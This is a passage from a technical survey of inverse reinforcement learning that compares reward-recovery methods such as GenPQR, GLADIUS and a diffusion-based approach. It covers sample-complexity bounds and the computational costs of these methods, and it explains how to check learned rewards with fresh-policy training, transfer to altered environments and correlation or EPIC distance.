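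The guarantee bounds the error in the reward by the errors of the classifier and the regressions, multiplied by factors that measure coverage. One factor is the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). With replacement as the anchor, the ratio for a good machine is 1/0.1 = 10. If μ is the expert's policy, the ratio is 1. The bound also requires the regression model to be able to represent the target closely in every round. This matters because, as Kang and colleagues point out, repeated fitting of this kind can diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the right answer. GLADIUS instead minimises one fixed objective.

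The experiments used a simulated environment with five-dimensional states, γ = 0.9 and 100 seeds. The main comparison was with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates the anchor's values only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. Both methods used the same estimate of the expert's policy.

| Trajectories of 10 decisions | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
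|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage was largest when anchor actions were scarce. With 40 possible actions instead of five, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

A separate comparison suggests that a reward-policy loop adds little here. GenPQR's error was 0.37 with a cloned policy in step 1 and 0.63 with a policy from AIRL, which alternates between updating a classifier and a policy. The whole procedure also took more than five times as long with AIRL. Using log π directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40.

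The flexible normalisation also lets the program use data that most IRL methods can't. In a test with 20 actions, a second dataset recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. Its average reward in each state served as g, and the expert's policy served as μ. The error fell to 0.21 with 5,000 extra trajectories, compared with 0.44 for the anchor version, but there was no gain with only 100. A hospital with outcome records from the same doctors might have this kind of data.

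### Reading Q-values from a diffusion policy

With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the program can't list the actions and compare their probabilities, so Chen and colleagues use gradients instead. They train a diffusion policy, which generates actions by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To do this, the network learns which direction to move a noisy action to make it more like the expert's. That direction is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and V doesn't depend on the action, this is also the gradient of Q.

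The method then runs each of these steps once:

1. Train the diffusion policy on the demonstrations.
2. Train a Q-network so that its slopes match the diffusion policy's at slightly noisy expert actions. A further term keeps the Q-value of each expert action above those of nearby actions by a set margin.
3. Train a value network V to minimise the average of exp(Q − V) − (Q − V) − 1 over actions from a reference policy. The minimum is where exp(Q − V) averages 1, so V is the log of the average of exp(Q).
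4. Train an offset b(s), which the program adds to both Q and V.
5. Refit V to the adjusted Q, then train the reward network to match Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

The offset is necessary because the slopes of Q don't determine its values. If the expert's actions in some state scatter around 2, so that Q = −(a − 2)² has the right slopes, then Q = 50 − (a − 2)² has them too. Chen and colleagues prove that, with an exact diffusion policy, the Q-network is correct except for an unknown constant added in each state.

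To choose these numbers, step 4 minimises the average of

(Q(s,a) + b(s) − γ(V(s′) + b(s′)))²

together with a small penalty on b² and a term that sets the value to zero in absorbing states, where the episode is effectively over. The squared quantity is the implied reward. Apart from the absorbing states, then, the program doesn't discover the offset from the data. It picks the smallest rewards in the family, much as IQ-Learn's squared penalty does. The expression also squares a single sampled next state, so in a random environment it would have the same variance bias that GLADIUS corrects.

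When Chen and colleagues removed the offset, results got worse on mazes, kitchen tasks, Push-T and the pen task. This shows that the choice of offset affects how useful the reward is for training, but it does not show that the chosen offset was the expert's.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the tests with half and a quarter of the demonstrations. The full sets held 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for Push-T and the pen, and 19 for the kitchen. Performance fell as the data shrank, and they attribute this to having fewer expert actions around which to reconstruct Q.

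The method was faster than its rivals, but its accuracy depends on settings that are hard to choose offline. The table gives the success rate of a policy trained on the recovered reward:

| Maze | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 1, eight times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 57% | 98% | 61% | 68% |
| Medium | 24% | 39% | 26% | 25% |
| Large | 18% | 31% | 24% | 25% |

A user with only a log can't measure these success rates, so can't tell which margin is best. The choice of reference policy also affects the return. On Hopper, a Gaussian reference led to a return of 3,868 and a uniform one to 3,414, but on Walker the uniform reference did better. The method also trains on trajectories collected with the reference policy. If those already exist, it needs no new interaction, but a hospital is unlikely to have records of randomly chosen treatments.

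### What expert data leave out

All these methods learn most about the actions the expert takes often. If the expert never takes an action in 300 comparable decisions, the action's true probability could still be about 1%, or one in a million, or even lower. In the softmax model, a probability of 1% puts the action's Q-value about 4.6 below that of the expert's usual choice, and a probability of one in a million puts it about 13.8 below. So the data can't distinguish an action that is slightly too slow from one that is fatal.

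Software has to put some number there. The GenPQR experiments, for example, kept every estimated probability at or above 0.01, which limits the gap to about 4.6. In the bus tests, the records included one maintenance at mileage 8 and none at 9 or 10. GLADIUS's network still produced a reward of −9.36 at mileage 10, where the true reward is −10. This is a good guess, helped by the true reward being linear in mileage. The two informed methods were closer because they were given the linear form in advance. Kang and colleagues claim to recover the reward only in states the expert can reach, and they assume that the expert takes every action there with positive probability.

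Slopes also can't be used to compare separate groups of actions. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20% of the time, and never drives through the middle. If the two groups of actions are equally spread out, the best action on the left should have a Q-value 1.39 higher than the best one on the right. But the slopes near each group show only where that group's peak is, not which peak is higher. Chen and colleagues' proof therefore covers only a connected neighbourhood of actions.

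Data from other agents can fill part of the gap. Records of poor drivers show where a car goes after a late turn, so they improve a transition model or a regression on next states. Offline ML-IRL can use such records to fit its world model. But the records don't show how much the expert dislikes late turns. To estimate that, the user needs either an assumption about the reward's form, such as a short list of features, or demonstrations from situations where the expert has a reason to choose differently.

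### The forward solve that remains

GLADIUS, GenPQR and the loop-free method each produce a reward, and turning it into a policy takes one forward solve, compared with 200 in the earlier estimate. Chen et al. and Park each got their test scores by using SAC to train a policy on the finished reward. They learned the reward offline but trained the policy in the environment, so a user who can't do that shouldn't expect the same scores.

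If only the reward has changed, for instance because a firm adds a bonus, Kang and colleagues suggest adding the bonus to the recovered reward, labelling the logged transitions with the sum, and running an offline solver such as CQL once. The new policy can be trusted only where the log covers the actions it takes. If the transitions have changed, the logged next states are no longer correct, and the user needs a model of the new environment to plan in.

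Kang and colleagues expected cloning to beat GLADIUS at imitation in the original environment, but the two performed about equally well on Lunar Lander. With one demonstration, GLADIUS reached 107% of the expert's score and cloning reached 103%. With seven, GLADIUS reached 101% and cloning reached 106%. These differences are smaller than the spread between episodes, so cloning is the better choice for this task because it is simpler.

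## How many samples and how much computation are needed

One demonstration was enough on Lunar Lander, but it may not be enough on other problems. Theorists therefore study how much data an algorithm needs on the hardest problem of a given size, and whether a different algorithm could need less.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses three resources. Expert demonstrations show which actions the expert takes. Environment samples show where actions lead, including actions the expert avoids. Computing time is needed to turn both into a reward. A theorem that bounds one of these usually does not bound the other two, and readers can easily mistake a bound on samples for a bound on running time.

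### Estimating every reward that fits

It is hard to grade an algorithm that returns one reward when so many rewards fit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask for the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward between −1 and 1 under which the expert's policy is optimal. There is no entropy bonus here. At each time step, every such reward has the form

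r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V′(s′)] − loss(s,a)

V and V′ are functions of the state, V for this step and V′ for the next. The loss is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. This formula is the strictly optimal counterpart of Cao and colleagues' formula. A learner needs only the transition probabilities and which actions the expert ever takes to write down the set.

For the earlier expert who always keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, the feasible set was x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0.62x, where x and y are the rewards for keeping a good and a worn machine. A learner that estimates that good machines wear out 40% of the time, when the true rate is 50%, gets y ≤ 0.66x instead.

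The Hausdorff distance between two sets of rewards is the farthest that any reward in either set is from the closest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is the largest difference in any single entry. Here the farthest reward is x = 1 and y = 0.66, which is 0.04 from the true set. An algorithm estimates the feasible set to accuracy ε with confidence 1 − δ if, on every problem, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

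### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Metelli and colleagues give the learner a generative model, which returns a sampled next state and a sampled expert action for any state, action and time step it asks about. Even with this access, if the transition probabilities can change from step to step, there are problems on which any such algorithm needs on the order of

H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

calls on average. For S = 100, A = 4, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 320 million and the bracket is 3 + 100, so the product is about 3 × 10¹⁰.

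The S in the bracket appears because the learner doesn't know which reward will matter. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner has sampled it 10,000 times. If V is fixed in advance and equals +1 in half the states and −1 in the rest, the estimate of its average is typically off by about 0.01. But the feasible set contains rewards built from every possible V, including the one that equals +1 in the states sampled too often and −1 in those sampled too rarely. For that V, the error is about 0.08. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 64 times as many samples, and this multiple grows in proportion to S.

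The proof uses a family of problems in which the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, and every other action makes each of those states slightly more or less likely. There are roughly 2^S patterns of these changes, and the learner has to identify the right one. The log(1/δ) term comes from a simpler family, in which one unknown action is slightly more likely than the others to reach a good state.

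A simple algorithm matches the bound. It takes one sample for every combination of state, action and time step, computes how wrong its transition estimates could still be, and repeats until that error is small enough. In the worst case, choosing samples more carefully can reduce the number needed only by constant and logarithmic factors.

Those constants matter a great deal in practice. The lower bound holds for δ up to 1/32. At δ = 0.03, with all constants included, it is about 7 million calls, while the guarantee for uniform sampling is about 3 trillion. At 10,000 samples per second, these would take about 11 minutes and ten years, respectively. The formula is a better guide to scaling than to the total number of samples. For example, doubling a large S roughly quadruples the data needed. If the transition probabilities are the same at every time step, one factor of H disappears.

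All of this concerns environment samples. Metelli and colleagues state their main theorems for a known expert policy. If the policy is unknown, the learner has to find every action the expert ever takes, and the number of queries this requires depends on how rare the rarest action is. If the expert takes each of its actions at least 10% of the time, 114 queries in each state and time step are enough to see them all with 95% confidence, for a total of 228,000 in the example. If the rarest action has a probability of 0.1%, the total is 24 million.

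### Restricted rewards and separability

Most users restrict the reward, often to depend only on the state, and the bound doesn't apply to restricted rewards. Suppose an expert chooses one action, which leads to one of two states. The expert's action reaches the first state 50.1% of the time, and the alternative reaches it 50% of the time. A learner who estimates 49.9% for the expert's action will conclude that the reward can't be higher in the first state than in the second. If the true reward is +1 in the first state and −1 in the second, the closest reward in the estimated set is zero in both, so a mistake of 0.2 percentage points causes an error of 1 in the reward. A reward that could also depend on the action could have stayed close to the true one by adding a tiny bonus for the expert's action. Metelli and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, and others for rewards that must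 stay the same over time or must separate the expert's action from the alternatives by a margin.

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) had already avoided this problem by assuming β-strict separability, which applies to state-only rewards. This condition holds if some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least β in every state. The paper's algorithm finds the smallest reward that makes the expert's action better by at least 1 under the estimated transitions. If the estimates are accurate enough relative to β, the expert is also optimal for that reward under the true transitions.

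The stated number of samples is on the order of S² log(SA)/β², which grows without limit as β approaches zero. The full theorem also includes the factors 1/(1 − γ)⁴ and 1/α, where α is the smallest chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start. For any one way of choosing actions, these chances add up to 1, so α is at most 1/S and the number of samples grows at least as fast as S³. With S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.95, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ samples.

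Komanduru and Honorio (2021) prove in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that separable problems can require on the order of S log S samples, or about 460 here. They construct many two-action problems that share the expert's action and differ in where the other action leads, so that each reward is correct for only one problem. A large gap remains between 460 and 10¹⁶. Metelli and colleagues' lower bound doesn't close it, because that bound applies to learning the whole set, while these two papers concern finding a single reward that works.

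### Whether IRL is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the formula for feasible rewards as a function, which they call the reward mapping, that takes V and a table of losses and returns a reward. The true mapping uses the true transitions, while the learner's mapping uses estimates. They compare the two by giving both the same V and losses and measuring how much an evaluation policy's value differs under the resulting rewards, averaged over the states that policy visits. The error is the largest difference over all the inputs the user cares about. Unlike a maximum over every state, this error gives no weight to states the policy never reaches, so it suits learners without a generative model.

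Their offline algorithm estimates the transitions from logged episodes and then applies pessimism to the rewards, so that with high probability no estimated reward exceeds the true one. A policy that does well on such a reward also does well on the true one, provided the two rewards nearly agree about some near-optimal policy. The number of episodes is on the order of

H⁴ S C log(M)/ε²

when ε is small. C measures coverage, by averaging how much more often the evaluation policy takes each action in each state than the policy behind the log. M counts the distinguishable functions V among the inputs.

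Apart from the log(M) factor, this bound has the same form as bounds for offline reinforcement learning with a known reward, which is why Zhao and colleagues describe IRL as not much harder. That factor is small for a short list of candidate rewards, but if every possible V is allowed, it is roughly S, the same extra factor as before. The comparison also depends on C, which is infinite if the logged data never contain an action that the evaluation policy takes, and then there is no guarantee. When the data record a sampled expert action in each state, the theorem also requires a minimum probability for every action the expert uses.

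For a learner that can explore, the upper bound on the number of episodes scales as H⁴SA log(M)/ε², but Zhao and colleagues prove it only for ε below 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). In the running example that threshold is 5 × 10⁻²⁸, so the theorem describes the limit of very small ε and is no use for planning an experiment. Their lower bound has min(S, A) where the upper bound has S, so the two scale the same way with the number of states only if there are at least as many actions as states.

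*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives a cleaner answer for a relaxed version of the problem, described below. If the learner must handle every possible reward, it needs on the order of H³SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ)) exploration episodes, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Reward-free exploration, in which a reinforcement learner explores before it is given the reward, has the same rate. If there are only a few rewards, all known in advance, the S inside the parentheses drops out.

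### What a fixed dataset can settle

The feasible set cannot be fully recovered offline, even with unlimited data, because the log may contain no transitions for some actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore estimate two sets, one contained in the true feasible set and one containing it. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition table consistent with the log, and the super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such table.

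In the earlier machine example, the expert always replaces a worn machine, so a log of only the expert's decisions never shows whether a worn machine would stay worn or recover if kept. If it might recover, replacing it is certain to be optimal only when y ≤ 0. If it would stay worn, replacing it is optimal for y up to 0.62x. More demonstrations from this expert therefore can't establish whether replacement is optimal for rewards with y between 0 and 0.62x.

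Lazzati and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With data from a deterministic expert alone, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Such a function can't represent a case where the expert gives up an immediate gain to avoid trouble later. They point out that this brings IRL closer to behavioral cloning. A second log, from a policy that also tries other actions, removes the restriction wherever it records those actions leading to different states from the expert's action.

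The expert's log only has to contain every state the expert visits, so its required size doesn't depend on ε. The exploratory log has to be large enough to estimate transition probabilities accurately, so its size grows with 1/ε². One of the two algorithms, PIRLO, also widens the gap between the sets to allow for sampling error. It can then check a reward from another IRL method and report, with high probability, that the reward is feasible, that it isn't, or that the data are insufficient to decide. Widening the gap adds a term that grows with H⁶ to the bound.

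### Large state spaces and a softer target

A table of 100 states is tiny, and larger problems are usually handled by assuming structure. In a linear Markov decision process, rewards and transition probabilities are linear combinations of d known features, and ordinary reinforcement learning then needs a number of samples that depends on d instead of the number of states, S. Learning the feasible set still requires a number of samples that grows with S, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* with a short example. The expert makes one decision, in one of S states, and the reward is θ for the first action and 0 for the second, whatever the state. If the expert picks the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if it picks the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 makes every choice optimal. A learner who has skipped even one state can't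 tell these cases apart, so it needs at least S expert queries.

Demonstrations are the scarce resource here. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, the 2024 paper on large state spaces gives an exploration bound of order H⁵d/ε² × (d + log(1/δ)), which does not depend on the number of states, S.

The 2025 paper extends the negative result to experts that may be suboptimal by up to a known tolerance, but the extension is weaker than it sounds. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a million states, the two sets in the proof differ by only about one ten-millionth in θ, so the proof rules out only algorithms that guarantee an accuracy finer than that.

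This suggests dropping the sharp boundary altogether, and reward compatibility does so. For any reward, compute

(best possible return) − (expert's return)

A feasible reward scores zero, and a higher score means a worse fit. With θ = 1 and one exception among a million equally likely states, the reward scores one millionth, whereas the feasible set would exclude it. The user sets a threshold and accepts every reward that scores below it.

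A low score is weak evidence about what the expert wants. For example, the zero reward always scores zero. Lazzati and colleagues also describe an expert who eats a muffin, likes cake almost as much and hates soup. A reward that puts soup slightly above the muffin, and cake far below both, scores just 0.01 because the demonstrations contain only muffins.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the two parts of the score from separate data. It uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's return, and one round of reward-free exploration to estimate the best possible return for any later reward. The table uses the running example, with returns between −20 and 20, an error of 2 and δ = 0.05. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparisons between rows mean much.

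| Target | Expert episodes | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mapping, every V, judged on the expert's own policy | 60 million | none |
| The same, with about 150 candidates for V | 3 million | none |
| Compatibility of any reward | 2.4 million | 82 million |
| Compatibility of rewards linear in 10 features | 60,000 | 82 million |
| The same, with transitions linear in those features too | 60,000 | 104 million, for any number of states |

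A short feature list reduces the number of demonstrations needed but not the amount of exploration. The value in the last row is no lower than the one above it because its bound grows with H⁵, although that bound does not depend on the number of states.

Estimating the expert's average return takes far fewer demonstrations for a single reward chosen before looking at them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives about 740 episodes for the same accuracy. Someone who has fitted a reward can use this bound by holding back some demonstrations from the fitting and estimating the expert's return on those.

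Lazzati and colleagues showed in 2025 that the same rates hold for suboptimal experts, and they added an offline version for tabular problems. Their offline bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the logged data. They did not resolve the offline case with linear structure.

### Why a sample bound doesn't settle the cost of the inner loop

CATY-IRL still has a kind of inner loop, because it must run a planning step for every reward it tests to find the best possible return. None of the figures in the table includes this computation. However, CATY-IRL doesn't need to explore again for each reward. It collects samples in a single round of exploration, stores them, and can then use them to plan for any number of rewards.

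In the running example, planning is one backward pass of H × S² × A = 800,000 operations, so planning for 200 rewards takes well under a second. Collecting 82 million episodes at 10,000 steps per second takes about two days. With a robot and a neural network, planning can easily take longer than collecting data, because each planning step is a training run inside a learned model. A theorem that bounds only the number of episodes doesn't limit the time spent on this training.

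The A^H bound from the million-leaf tree and the guarantees for expert resets also count interactions. The A^H bound is consistent with the polynomial bounds here because the tree has about two million states, so a bound that is polynomial in S is still exponential in H. The convergence rates of single-loop methods count updates, which is closer to computing time, but most of them assume that each update has accurate Q-values.

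The reward mapping needs no forward solve, because a formula gives the reward from V and the losses. But the user has to choose V. If the reward must be a combination of ten features, most choices of V give a reward that does not have this form, and finding a V that does requires a separate computation.

For a table with known transitions, that search isn't hard in any formal sense. Ng and Russell's linear program finds a solution in polynomial time. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, carry the idea over to continuous states and actions. They work with costs c instead of rewards, and look for c and a value function u that satisfy

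c(s,a) + γE[u(s′)] ≥ u(s)

for every state and action, with equality where the expert goes. A further linear condition excludes trivial answers such as zero cost.

In a continuous space, the optimisation program for inverse reinforcement learning has infinitely many unknowns and infinitely many inequalities. Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict the unknowns to combinations of a fixed list of functions and impose the inequalities only at randomly drawn states and actions. They use results from randomised optimisation to limit how often the solution can violate the inequalities that were not drawn, and derive the number of draws needed for a given accuracy. They also bound the further error from using finitely many demonstrations and simulated next states. The method never calls a reinforcement learning solver, but it assumes that the costs and transitions vary smoothly. Its answer can be only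 as good as the list of functions allows, and that list may have to be very long when there are many state variables.

Some hardness results exist for particular steps of the computation. The 1989 result on exponential growth that Rawat and Rust cite concerns solving the forward problem, so it applies to the nested loop but not necessarily to a method that starts from the expert's policy and never solves the forward problem. In the offline setting, the difficulty comes from uncertain transitions. Testing exactly whether a reward belongs to PIRLO's original sets requires solving a bilinear program, which Lazzati and colleagues call a difficult problem in general. Their practical version allows a different transition table on each side of every comparison. This reduces the test to about HS²A log S operations, a little more than one forward solve, but leaves more rewards undecided.

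## Checking the reward and the claimed savings

Published experiments, like the theorems, usually cover only one of the resources a method uses. A method can save interactions by making more network updates, or save training hours by leaving the user to train the policy. A reader has to check which resources each paper reports before comparing two methods.

### What the count leaves out

Swamy and colleagues plot FILTER's performance against the number of interactions used to train the policy. Each round uses 5,000 interactions for this and then runs four complete episodes to update the reward. The plot doesn't count those episodes, which can last 1,000 steps each. A round can therefore take 9,000 interactions, and a run that ends at 1 million on the plot may have used 1.8 million.

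The baseline ran the same extra episodes, so both methods are treated alike in the plots. But some versions of GAIL don't need those episodes, because they update the reward with trajectories already in the replay buffer. FILTER can't do this, since a learner that starts in expert states stores only the ends of episodes. If a version of GAIL used 5,000 interactions per round in total, FILTER would use fewer interactions overall only if it needed fewer than five-ninths as many rounds.

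With offline methods, the computation missing from the reported time tends to come at the end. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the hours they published for the loop-free method include the SAC training used to produce policies from its rewards. On the smallest maze, the loop-free method took 0.43 hours and AIRL, which trains a policy as it learns the reward, took 1.38. If the 0.43 hours exclude SAC training and that training takes more than 0.95 hours, AIRL produces a policy sooner. A user who wants the reward for a different environment must train a new policy there with either method, so the loop-free method is still faster for that purpose.

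Tuning also takes time. Repeating Chen and colleagues' search over seven combinations of settings on the smallest maze would take about two hours, even if every run reused one diffusion policy. Choosing the best reward would require training seven policies.

### Hours under an equal step budget

The loop-free paper is unusual in reporting hours for many methods on the same hardware, and the table gives a selection of them. DRAIL is an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model as its classifier. The loop-free figures include the time spent training the diffusion policy.

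| Task | AIRL | DRAIL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | Offline ML-IRL | Loop-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 1.70 | 6.88 | 9.76 | 3.09 | 0.43 |
| Large maze | 6.88 | 3.05 | 10.88 | 13.33 | 5.52 | 1.80 |
| Kitchen | 9.55 | 3.33 | 13.72 | 18.42 | 6.83 | 1.87 |
| Push-T | 1.57 | 1.95 | 8.55 | 9.50 | 2.10 | 0.62 |
| Robot hand | 4.83 | 7.50 | 14.88 | 18.52 | 6.53 | 1.71 |

The loop-free method was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the next-fastest method, depending on the task. The ranking of the other methods is hard to predict from their loop structure. ML-IRL has a single loop but was the slowest method on every task. IQ-Learn doesn't store a separate reward, yet it took five times as long as AIRL on the small maze. Running time also depends on how many network updates a program makes per step and on how well the code is written.

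Every method in this comparison processed the same number of steps, so the hours measure how long a method takes per step, not how long it takes to find a useful reward. Suppose one method needs an hour to process all the steps and finds a good reward only at the end, while another needs five hours but finds a good reward after a tenth of the steps. The second method finds a good reward in half an hour, but the table would still show it as five times slower.

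Steps also differ between methods, since an online step is an environment interaction and an offline step is a transition drawn from a stored dataset. The difference may be small in a fast simulator. On a physical robot running at 20 steps per second, a million interactions take about 14 hours, excluding computation, while drawing a million stored transitions takes no robot time. A more useful figure would be the total time, including interaction and tuning, until a policy trained on the reward reaches a fixed score.

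### Training a fresh policy

Diwan and colleagues tested AIRL and found that a new policy trained on the finished reward can do far worse than the original policy, which learned alongside the reward.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated why this happens in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from simulated preferences between short clips of behaviour rather than from demonstrations. On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the original policy but made the fresh policies worse. They suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly clips of good behaviour, so the learned reward is a poor guide for a policy that is just starting to train. If so, IRL users should be concerned too, because expert demonstrations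 show almost only good behaviour. Online IRL methods do use the learner's early failures, but the reward keeps changing and may lose what it learned from them.

In a second experiment, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and a single reward network sometimes gave it values that were too high. Some newly trained policies then went to the outer room and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks eliminated these failures but had little effect on the original policies, so testing only the original policies would not have revealed the problem.

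The test can also show that a reward is better than it looks. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, trained fresh SAC policies on rewards learned from one demonstration per task. The table gives returns as a fraction of the expert's, with f-IRL averaged over its three versions:

| Task | Maximum-entropy IRL: original policy, fresh policy | f-IRL: original policy, fresh policy |
|---|---|---|
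| Hopper | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.89, 0.88 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.94, 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.82 |

On Ant, the original maximum-entropy policy reached only 54% of the expert's return, but a new policy trained on its reward reached 79%. For AIRL on Half-Cheetah, the result fell from 0.19 with the original policy to −0.03 with a new policy trained on AIRL's reward.

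The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that newly trained policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the reward-learning stage had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps in both stages. This is a reasonable workaround, but it means the reward is safe only under limited optimisation.

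A user should therefore train several fresh policies, for at least as long as anyone will later train on the reward, and plot the return under the learned reward beside the real outcome. If the return keeps rising while the outcome gets worse, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward. If there is no true reward to compare against, the user can measure the outcome by success rate or by agreement with demonstrations that weren't used to fit the reward.

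### Changing the dynamics

A reward can pass the fresh-policy test even if it captures little of what the expert wanted. For example, the logarithm of the expert's policy, used as a reward, trains a new policy well in the original environment. The user has to change the environment to test whether a reward carries over to other environments.

Zeng and colleagues did this in 2022 with a simulated four-legged ant. The expert was a healthy ant running forward, and the test environment disabled two legs, so the ant needed a new gait. In the first row below, each method learned a reward on the healthy ant, and a new policy was then trained with that reward on the disabled ant. In the second row, each method ran from scratch on the disabled ant, using the healthy ant's single demonstration.

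| What transfers | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | −1.04 | 130.3 | 156.45 | 187.69 | 320.15 |
| The demonstration | −11.78 | −5.39 | 188.85 | 221.51 | 320.15 |

ML-IRL's reward transferred best, though it produced only 59% of the return available with the true reward. Rerunning ML-IRL on the disabled ant gave even better results, but this requires a complete IRL run for each new environment instead of one forward solve.

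AIRL's 130.3 is probably not a new measurement, because Ni and colleagues had published the same figure for the same test two years earlier. They also reported 145.5 for maximum-entropy IRL, ahead of f-IRL's 141.1. Maximum-entropy IRL uses essentially the same reward gradient as ML-IRL, so much of the gap between its 145.5 and ML-IRL's 187.69 may come from the implementation.

A test like this is informative only if the old behaviour fails in the new environment. Ni and colleagues checked this by taking a GAIL policy trained on the healthy ant and running it on the disabled one, where it scored −29.9. Chen and colleagues tested PIRO's reward by adding wind to LunarLander, a simulated landing task. They report that most landings succeeded, but not how the original policy performed in the same wind, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

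Testing in only one changed environment may also miss an error in the learned reward, because the error shows up only where it affects behaviour. Villin and colleagues therefore measure the loss in every available environment and report the largest. The loss is the best possible return minus the return of the policy trained on the learned reward, both measured under the true reward. If a learned reward achieves 95%, 94%, 93%, 92% and 20% of the best return in five environments, the average is 79%, even though the policy does badly in the fifth.

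### Comparing with a known reward

In a simulator with a known reward, the user can compare the two rewards directly. In the loop-free paper, Chen and colleagues did so on the same state-action samples for every method. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the learned values follow a straight-line relationship with the true ones, and Spearman's measures how well the two agree on which samples rank higher. These are averages over six tasks:

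| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Garg and colleagues had reported a much higher figure for IQ-Learn, a Pearson correlation of 0.99 on Hopper. They used a different task, and they correlated the total rewards of whole episodes instead of the rewards at each step. Totals can correlate highly even when the errors at each step are large. Suppose the true reward at each step is the episode's overall quality, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 across episodes, plus variation that is independent at each step and has a standard deviation of 1. A learned reward that captures the quality but replaces the variation with unrelated noise of the same size has a correlation of 0.2 with the true reward step by step. Over episodes of 1,000 steps, the variation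 and the noise largely average out, and the correlation between totals is 0.996.

A low correlation can also be misleading, because of potential shaping. Suppose a path has four steps with true rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, and we add a potential that rises by 1 at each of the first three steps and returns to zero at the end. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and −2. The total is still 1 and the optimal policy is the same, but the correlation with the original rewards is −1. IQ-Learn's penalty and the loop-free method's offset each determine which of many equivalent rewards is learned, so the correlation scores of both methods partly depend on whether the simulator's designer happened to write a similar reward.

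*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that removes this effect. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) sets out, the program first replaces each reward r(s,a,s′) with

r(s,a,s′) + γE[r(s′,A,S′)] − E[r(s,A,S′)] − γE[r(S,A,S′)]

where the capital letters are random states and actions. Any potential shaping cancels. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. In the 2020 experiments, this distance predicted how well policies trained on a learned reward performed, even in unseen environments. However, the formula draws the two states independently, so it also scores jumps that the environment may never allow and where the learned reward had no training data.

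A learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still have rare, large errors. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across 10,000 sampled states, and the learned reward is exact except at one state with an average true reward, where it is too high by 10. The correlation is 0.995, but an agent trained on the learned reward will probably go to that state and stay there if it can. Errors outside the sample don't affect the correlation. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained directly on the true rewards from an expert's episodes in a small grid world. It matched the true reward closely on those transitions, but its outputs changed sharply when the grid contained a second goal. A policy trained on the distorted reward still did well there. In another variant, the reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the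 goal, giving a return of zero.

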